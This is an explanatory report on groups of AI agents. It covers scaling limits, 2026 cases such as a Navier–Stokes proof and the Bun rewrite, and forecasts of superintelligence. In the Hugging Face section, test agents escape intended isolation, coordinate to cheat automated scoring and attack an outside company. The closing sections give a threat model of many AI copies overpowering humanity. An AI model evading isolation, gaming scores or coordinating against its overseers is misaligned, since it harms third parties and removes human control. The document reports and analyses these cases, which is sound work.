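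The same problem affects the parallelisation exponent in the growth models. With an exponent of 0.5, a hundred agents get ten times as much done as one, which is close to the roughly nine times predicted by Amdahl's law if 90 per cent of the work can be divided. With ten thousand agents, the growth model predicts a hundred times as much, whereas Amdahl's law still predicts about ten. Researchers would need to test teams of several hundred agents to find out which is closer to the truth.

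Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. A company with a thousand times as many agents would probably take on bigger projects, as companies do when they hire more people. If the part that can't be divided stays the same while the rest grows with the workforce, a thousand agents can do about 900 times as much as one in the same time. This is Gustafson's law, which Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest studying in later experiments. Research may offer enough separate problems for the work to grow this way, but a single question about a film director's school does not.

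Larger teams would also need a different structure. If the formula for turns in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* held for a thousand agents, they would need about 400,000 turns to complete one task. If they instead worked in groups of ten, with the hundred group leaders forming ten more groups and the leaders of those forming one more, there would be 111 groups. At 157 turns per group, they would need about 17,000 turns in total. This only works if the task can be split up in the same way, and every layer adds another summary that may leave out something important.

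Bertalanič and Fortuna cite a larger experiment, *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025), in which Chen Qian and colleagues connected more than a thousand agents and found that the gains levelled off. But the agents in all these experiments were ready-made models following instructions, mostly on tasks that take minutes. Developers could train agents to work together, give them different specialities, and let them keep shared records over months. That might remove much of the confusion over who was editing which file, but a mistake shared by every copy would also have much longer to spread before anyone noticed it.

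## Large AI collectives observed in 2026

During 2026, AI companies ran groups of agents far larger than any in the controlled experiments. Some of these groups did remarkable things, but the companies wanted results and did not try to learn why a group worked. A success could be due to the number of agents, how well they were organised, or the model they all ran on. If the number of agents matters most, a company can do better by buying more chips, but if the model matters most, a large group may only finish sooner.

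### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of an initially smooth flow can grow without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents proved that it can. Their example is a vortex that spirals inward, getting thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite.

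The work began on 1 September, when OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They set agents to work on all the open ones, using an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its best public model. Staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, and asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

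Other agents tried easier problems. Nearly 100 agents answered a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run, and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started.

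The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were very long, nearly all the agents' effort went into their own reasoning. The small teams in controlled experiments often used much of their budget talking to each other.

The Euler result is the best evidence that the model mattered more than the number of agents. A hundred agents solved an open research problem in 50 hours. That is 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1 per cent of what 10,000 agents would put in over 88 hours. The problem was easier than Navier–Stokes, though, so a hundred agents might still have failed at Navier–Stokes.

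Organisation clearly helped too, and much of it came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, who chose the Euler problem as an intermediate step and decided when to concentrate on Navier–Stokes. The rumour may also have helped, because people will spend more on a problem if they think somebody has just solved it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars.

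The rumour turned out to concern Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before its release. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Human mathematicians were also getting close. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next prize problem solved.

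OpenAI also used GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The translation took another 17 hours. A successful check makes a faulty step very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve. In September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think anybody had completely verified the 166-page paper "on the human side". By 22 September, the mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

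Proofs suit groups of agents unusually well, because the agents can divide a long argument into smaller claims and check each one. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do at work such as strategy, where ideas are hard to test. Success in one field also falls well short of Bostrom's standard for a collective superintelligence. But it does show that a group of agents under human direction can produce a major result that the people directing it had not found themselves.

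### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He is not a neutral judge, because Anthropic employs him, owns Bun and made the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

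The number of agents was surprisingly small. Sumner ran about 50 workflows over the 11 days, each a repeating cycle of writing, reviewing and correcting. No more than four workflows ran at once, with 16 agents in each, so the peak was about 64 agents.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns in the code, then tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, the agents were interfering with each other's unsaved work. He banned the commands that caused the problem and gave each workflow its own copy of the project. Teams in the controlled experiments had similar trouble when they divided up the work themselves.

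At least two other agents reviewed each agent's code. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This is a sensible way to use identical copies. They may share blind spots, but a copy that hasn't read the writer's reasoning is less likely to accept the code for the same bad reason.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the first translation took about two days, and none of it worked. Agents then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that prevented the program from compiling. Much of the remaining time went on getting it to pass Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The translation was the easiest part to divide, so it took only a small share of the total time, as Amdahl's law would predict.

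The new version passed all the tests on six platforms before Sumner adopted it. It introduced 19 known faults, which his team has since fixed, and corrected 128 bugs in the previous release. The programmer Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found convincing evidence that it was running the new version of Bun.

Most of the speed came from using 64 agents, which put in nearly two years of agent time in 11 days. The result worked for other reasons. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, and the tests showed the agents when they had failed. Sumner also watched the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions when something went wrong. Even under these conditions, a weaker model might have produced code that reviewers could not fix, but nobody has repeated the project with one.

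### Thirty thousand agents in one company

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research or engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is three times as many as OpenAI used for its proof, but most of them presumably worked on separate jobs for different members of staff, so they were closer to a large pool of assistants than to a collective with a single aim.

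Anthropic also published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI on which level 0 means no AI involvement and level 5 means AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic describes as work that Claude "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

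These figures do not measure how much faster the research went. If people spent no time on 26 per cent of their work and the rest took as long as before, they would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because AI also helped with most of the rest, but time spent checking Claude's work would reduce it.

In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, released that month, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

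METR gave a higher estimate on 5 November, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

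METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considered this figure very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI had helped mainly as an assistant, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. This supports the view that AI is already speeding up AI research, but is much weaker evidence that groups of agents can do the research by themselves.

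The doubling warrants caution because the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate progress, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis.

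A larger number came from informal polls, in which staff guessed that Anthropic's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because making individuals faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If the guesses were right, the increase would suggest that the better model mattered a good deal, although staff may also have been running more agents by then.

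### More code than research

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. He still calculates that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which could be wrong if agents write longer programs than people would have. Kwa says that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

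Writing code is also only one step in releasing software. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for it. Agents that write code faster don't necessarily speed up these steps, and they can slow down review by producing more code to check.

AI collectives may still lack the judgement that research requires. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems could reproduce about 20 per cent of the published results in one test in 2024, and nearly all of them 15 months later. New research is harder, and according to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models. If agents can do a study's programming but choose the wrong question or misread the results, adding a thousand copies with the same judgement might only produce more studies with the same faults.

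### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult cybersecurity tasks organised themselves, whereas people had organised the agents in the cases above. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 eventually took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a report by OpenAI, both published on 26 August, describe the incident.

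Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for ways to cheat the automated scoring system. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* describes how one agent set up the main message board and more than 50 others found it within hours. Agents shared what they had learned, asked each other for help and divided large problems into smaller ones. The attack grew out of one of their attempts to learn more about the scoring, and they had not initially set out to attack anyone.

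A partial hierarchy developed. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of the total during the periods when it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated part of the work to others. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to this coordinator. If the sample was random, the share among all agents was probably between a sixth and a half. Most assignments came from other agents, so the group did not depend entirely on one leader.

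The large number of agents probably helped here. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one in a thousand chance of making some useful discovery, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one will make it. A message board then allows all the agents to benefit, rather than only the one that made the discovery. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* describes individual agents taking some of the decisive steps, in one case relying on information that another agent had shared. This resembles Henrich's model of culture, in which a large population helps because everyone can copy the luckiest or most skilful member.

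The agents in OpenAI's tests had similar tasks and obstacles, so one agent's discovery was useful to many others. They were also capable enough to recognise a good plan and carry out their share of it. Having many agents was not enough to produce cooperation, since the two million on MoltBook had ignored almost every question they were asked. OpenAI found that agents had already begun leaving notes for each other during training in May. If those notes helped them score well, training may have reinforced the habit, in which case the cooperation was less spontaneous than it looked in July.

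The messages suggest that some agents put the group's aims ahead of their own. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent as writing "We should obey collective". The agent tried to delay, then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its own task. Agents called such acts sacrifices, though this agent gave up a test result. This somewhat supports Bostrom's suggestion that copies of one program would find it easier than people do to work towards a shared goal, but it doesn't show that the 1,200 agents formed a single group agent. Showing that would take something like the causal test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose.

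The explanation of why the agents cooperated is also uncertain, more so than the numbers of agents and messages. METR's three investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They found it unreliable at this work. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident they would have.

None of these agents was a superintelligence, and no evidence suggests that the group was one by Bostrom's standard. Together they still divided up a complicated project, kept it going for days and did something OpenAI had tried to prevent. Evidence that individual agents are manageable is therefore not enough to predict what a thousand of them will do once they can communicate.

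### The same model, alone

To measure how much any of these groups gained from working together, researchers would have to compare it with a single agent that had the same model and computing budget. The single agent would also need much more time, because it can't use the budget as quickly. The table gives rough figures for this time, assuming the agent works at the same pace as each member of the group did.

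| Work | Agents at once | Time taken | Time for one agent to do as much work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler problem | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | About seven months |
| Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 100 years |
| Translation of Bun | Up to about 64 | 11 days | Up to about two years |

The Navier–Stokes figure is probably too high because it assumes that all 10,000 agents ran from the beginning. Even so, for anyone who wants a proof this decade, the group has an advantage over any single agent at that speed.

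That advantage in time doesn't show whether the group reasoned better. A single agent might need far fewer than 130 billion tokens, because it would not repeat other agents' work. It might also get stuck on a bad approach for years. Its working memory could not hold everything it had written, so it would have to leave notes for itself, much as the agents in a group leave messages for each other.

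A quicker test would run the same number of copies without communication and use Lean to check any proof they produced. If one copy succeeded about as soon as the group had, communication would have added little. Running an older model with the same organisation would show how much depended on the new model. OpenAI's account includes neither comparison. It also doesn't include a single-agent run on an equal budget, which would take only about seven months, at least for the Euler problem.

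## How forecasts define what they predict

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people range from 2027 to 2116. Some of this spread reflects disagreement about how fast AI is improving, but forecasters also disagree about what would count as matching or surpassing people. Some require a single system that is better than any expert, some require enough copies of a system to replace a company's staff, and others require machines that could do every job in the economy.

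### How long a task one agent can do

Many recent forecasts start from METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, and the time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. The length is in human working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

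METR also publishes a stricter version that requires 80 per cent success. The latest value that seems reliable is 3 hours and 6 minutes, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which METR added to its results on 8 May 2026. Less than three weeks earlier, the record had been 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). At 50 per cent success, METR could say only that the same model's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

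METR's time horizon describes a single agent, since it compares one agent's attempt with one person's working time. An organisation can take on a job that is too long for one employee by dividing it up. In the same month that METR published its Mythos figure, Jarred Sumner's agents translated Bun, which he estimated would have taken three engineers a year. That job came with unusually thorough tests, so it doesn't show that teams of agents can do any job of that size. But a forecast based only on the time horizon would leave out what such a team can do.

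### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its four milestones come after AI begins to take over the company's research.

| Milestone | What the AI has to do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
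| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the mental work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

All four milestones compare AI with an individual, but OpenBrain gets from one to the next by running many copies. In March it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast as normal, because coding is just one part of research and experiments still need computing power. By September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast. Progress is then about 50 times as fast as normal. In the research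 equation, the faster thinking would be enough to produce that speedup by itself, so the extra copies and skill only make up for the shortage of computing power.

Someone who defined superintelligence by comparison with organisations might date its arrival earlier in the same scenario. By June, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every month, although no single copy of Agent-3 is superintelligent and the human staff still double the pace. By September, the staff use the name "Agent-4" for the whole collective rather than for any one copy. In a scenario this fast, the choice of definition changes the date by six months at most. If progress were five times slower, which the AI Futures Project considered plausible, the choice could change the date by more than two years.

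The forecasters thought 2027 was one of the most likely years for a superhuman coder to arrive, but the scenario was not a firm prediction that all this would happen then. Eli Lifland's median was 2030, meaning he thought a superhuman coder was equally likely to arrive before or after that date.

Their later forecasts use a slightly different first milestone, the automated coder. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would sooner "lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI to write software. This compares two workforces, since the company could replace its staff with as many copies of the AI as it liked. A later milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, again compares AI with individuals, and requires it to be at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project's *AI Futures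 Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. These dates depend partly on how quickly METR's time horizon is doubling, which Kokotajlo estimated at every four months and Lifland at every four and a half. In the AI Futures Project's model, this difference alone would move Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028. Lifland had earlier given a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would follow within three.

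By August, their forecasts had moved slightly earlier again, and the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. A third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035. All these forecasts now assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible. Someone who agrees about the technology but expects regulation or long pauses in training would therefore expect later dates.

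The August forecasts also rely less on the time horizon. Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo had cut his own guess from three years to one. The forecasters prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes them twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that they would be about 20 times as fast by the time an automated coder exists. Going from 100 per cent extra speed to 1,900 per cent takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives about May 2028. If AI currently adds only 4 per cent, which he considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

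### AGI as a better employee

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts gave much later dates, for a much more demanding event. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee" on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour.

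The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, said 2047. These dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that AGI won't arrive this century. If that chance is included, the experts' answers imply that AGI becomes more likely than not only in the late 2050s, although medians from separate questions can't be combined exactly.

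The definition compares one system with one employee, but a single occupation in which AI lags is enough to delay the date at which it is met. A company could have millions of AI programmers and researchers, make discoveries faster than any human institution, and still not meet the definition because its AI was a mediocre negotiator. Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 and the panel's of 2050 could therefore both be right.

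Definitions don't explain the whole difference. The panel also forecast when AI would reach an 80 per cent time horizon of eight hours, which means the same thing to everyone. The median was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months from the Mythos result, it would have reached eight hours in October 2026, so experts were expecting a slowdown. They also expected the record at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and Mythos came close to that before the survey closed.

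The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an earlier survey of the panel, asked for forecasts relevant to whether AI-driven improvements in AI development will lead to an explosion of capabilities. Someone could expect such an explosion and still give a late date for AGI as the panel defines it, if they thought AI would become superb at research long before it could outperform good employees in every other occupation.

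### Tests that anyone can check

Some predictions are hard to assess because their terms are vaguely defined. Anthropic, for example, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term more precisely before estimating the chance that the prediction would come true, which it put at around 6 per cent.

The forecasting website Metaculus deals with this problem by listing specific tests. It has separate questions about the first "weakly general" AI system and the "first general" one. The second has to pass robotics tests as well as cognitive ones. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, it must also hold a two-hour conversation, using text, images and sound, with people who are trying to work out whether it is human.

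In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a betting market based on the first question, one person bet against weak AGI arriving by then because it had to be a "unified system" and play *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old video game. Requiring a unified system excludes a collection of specialised programs, however capable they are together. An AI that helped to solve a famous mathematics problem would not qualify either unless it also passed the other tests.

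Readings of the two forecasts in 2026 vary. One gives September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one, while another gives August 2028 and October 2032. The dates in each pair are three to four years apart, though people often use "AGI" for either system. On 4 September, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog gave the AGI date as February 2033. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that forecasters expected the weakly general system in January 2026, about 25 years sooner than they had expected in early 2020.

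An older set of forecasts, on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, shows that predictions for these terms can conflict. Forecasters expected weakly general AI in October 2027 and superintelligence about 42 months later, in spring 2031, but they did not expect the first general AI until July 2032. Taken literally, these forecasts put superintelligence more than a year before general intelligence. Different people may have answered each question, and the robotics tests for general AI could delay that milestone without delaying superintelligence.

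### Every task and every occupation

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work, using two definitions. The median date was 2047 for machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for machines being able to take over every occupation.

This is odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Machines that could do every task could do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap must come mainly from how people think about the two questions. They may find it easier to imagine a machine doing any particular task than one replacing a surgeon or a teacher. The AI Futures Project notes that the survey's answers also changed a lot depending on whether researchers gave a year for a fixed probability or a probability for a fixed year. It takes this as a sign that most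 experts haven't thought much about such forecasts.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier survey, from 2012 and 2013, in which 170 experts estimated how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The survey defined human-level AI as able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", and the median date for a 50 per cent chance of it was 2040. Superintelligence was defined as greatly surpassing "every human in most professions". This definition again compares AI with individuals, and it doesn't require AI to be better at everything.

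The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI, and a 75 per cent chance that it would arrive within 30. The second figure depends on who answered. It was 90 per cent among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, who gave over 40 per cent of the responses, and 50 per cent among the most cited AI researchers. Respondents estimated when superintelligence would arrive, not what would cause it. Someone could expect it within two years because AI would improve itself, or because companies would keep buying more chips.

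### More copies of the same system

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind extrapolate the supply of computing power rather than the ability of any one system. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, that spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Multiplying these gives the growth of *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms:

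$$1.5\times 2.5\times 3 = 11.25$$

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold a year. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gets more than thirtyfold by also counting better ways of using a model after its initial training, but that figure describes how capable the best models become.) After ten years of tenfold annual growth, effective compute would be ten billion times as large. For every copy of an AI that people can run today, they could then run ten billion, which is more than the number of human beings, even if no copy had become cleverer.

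Under the extrapolation, better chips and algorithms would make a fixed amount of AI work at least four times cheaper each year even if investment stopped growing. If a project like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof costs $4 million now, an equivalent one would cost about $4,000 in five years and $4 in ten. Genewein and colleagues call the result *cognitive industrialization*, in which mental work that AI can already do becomes a cheap commodity.

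They acknowledge that the real savings could be smaller. Much useful work might require larger and more expensive models, especially in cyber-defence, where attackers would also have better AI. Companies may also use most of the new computing power for research rather than for running copies. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, ten billion times as many copies would produce only 100,000 times as much research, if the exponent still held at that scale. That would still be an enormous change, but it could happen without any single system meeting an individual definition of superintelligence.

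### One trend, two sets of dates

The effect of the definition is easiest to see with a single trend. Suppose that AI counts as having arrived when it can complete a software project that would take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. This is a long way short of superintelligence, but one agent or a team could do it. Start from the Mythos figure of 3.1 hours at 80 per cent success in May 2026. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, the time until it reaches $H$ hours is

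$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{3.1}\right)$$

An individual definition requires one agent to do the whole project, so $H$ is 2,000. Under a collective definition, $H$ only has to be as long as the longest piece the team can't divide further. The table gives the dates for both the recent doubling time of four months and the older one of seven months.

| Who does the project | Horizon needed | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
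|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2,000 hours | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| A team, in pieces of one week | 40 hours | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| A team, in pieces of one day | 8 hours | October 2026 | February 2027 |

If the work is split into week-long pieces, the team reaches the threshold nearly two years before the single agent on the faster trend, and more than three years before it on the slower one. People who agreed about how fast AI was improving could still disagree by that much about when it would reach the threshold.

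The team's dates are optimistic, because the team has to get every piece right. If the project has 50 pieces and agents succeed at each 80 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them work at the first attempt is about one in 70,000. If a reliable test can identify the failures and five agents try each piece independently, the chance of finishing rises to 98 per cent. The real figure would be lower, because copies of one model tend to fail at the same things. The team also needs somebody to divide up the project correctly and fit the pieces together.

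The team's dates may even be too late for a job like translating Bun, which has good tests and clear divisions, since Sumner's agents had finished it by the end of May 2026. For a year of work on a new theory, where each step depends on the last and nobody can check the result until the end, the longest indivisible piece may be the whole project. The team would then have to wait until one member could do it alone.

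## Whether AI must be superhuman to be dangerous

Whether forecasts count single agents or teams also matters for safety. If AI can threaten humanity only when one system outthinks everybody, people have until the later forecast dates to prepare. They may have less time if enough AIs of ordinary ability could do the same damage.

### The argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI could overpower humanity without being any cleverer than people. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He considers only whether AI could do this if it tried, not whether it would want to.

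His argument depends on the difference between the cost of training an AI and the cost of running it. Companies commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips but need only a few dozen to run it, according to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. A company that has just trained a human-level AI therefore already owns the hardware to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that each copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the computation used for training could instead provide

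$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\times 3.15\times 10^{7}}\approx 3.2\times 10^{8}\ \text{copy-years}$$

or some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The comparison is conservative, because copies don't sleep. A year of continuous running is 8,760 hours, while a person works about 2,000, so 300 million copies would put in as many hours as 1.3 billion employees. They could also earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the chips they had.

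Both inputs are loosely based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as a guide to how much computation AI would need. Karnofsky chose figures for a human-level AI arriving around 2036. He says Cotra's central estimates would give even more copies, but later.

### Redoing the sum

No known training run has come close to 10<sup>30</sup> operations, so it is more useful now to ask how many workers existing hardware could support. In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated this for OpenAI. They estimated that the company ran its models on the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100s, which together can do about 10<sup>25</sup> useful operations a day. From this and usage data, they estimated that GPT-5 processed about 19 trillion tokens a day.

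The number of workers this represents depends on how much computation counts as one person's work. The second row of the table uses Karnofsky's figure for that computation and assumes the same hardware.

| What counts as one worker | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|
| The computing power of a human brain, at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second | About 100,000 |
| Karnofsky's figure of 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second | About 1.2 million |
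| The tokens GPT-5 uses to do a day's worth of METR's software tasks | 2.4–24 million |
| The tokens a person gets through by thinking for eight hours | About 80 million |

Denain and colleagues combined the last two methods and got a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. OpenAI used the other 56 per cent of its chips for training and experiments. If it switched those to running copies, as Karnofsky imagines, it would add about 9 million workers, for a total of 16 million, or about a twentieth of his figure.

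His estimate of the computation needed to run AI has held up better than one might expect. Epoch AI's figures imply that GPT-5 needs between about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations for each second of human work it replaces on METR's tasks. But OpenAI has much less hardware than he assumed for 2036.

The world has far more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the global stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents. If all of them ran GPT-5 as efficiently as OpenAI does, they could support about 290 million workers, close to Karnofsky's figure. The blogger Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert labour. At that rate, the global stock could do the work of about 120 million people working eight-hour days. Both totals are very uncertain, and both count only tasks that AI can already do.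 AI workers that were excellent at programming but couldn't run a supply chain would not be enough for a rebellion.

A developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed on 6 per cent of its computing power. They would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed, but they would already be superintelligent, so the argument no longer depends on numbers alone.

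### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky assumes that the copies would coordinate against people and doesn't try to prove it. He compares them to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids attacking until it sees a real chance of winning. He thinks there would probably be some warning signs, but civil wars also have them and still start quickly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that copies can organise themselves without permission, though they were trying to pass a test, which is a very different goal from overthrowing humanity.

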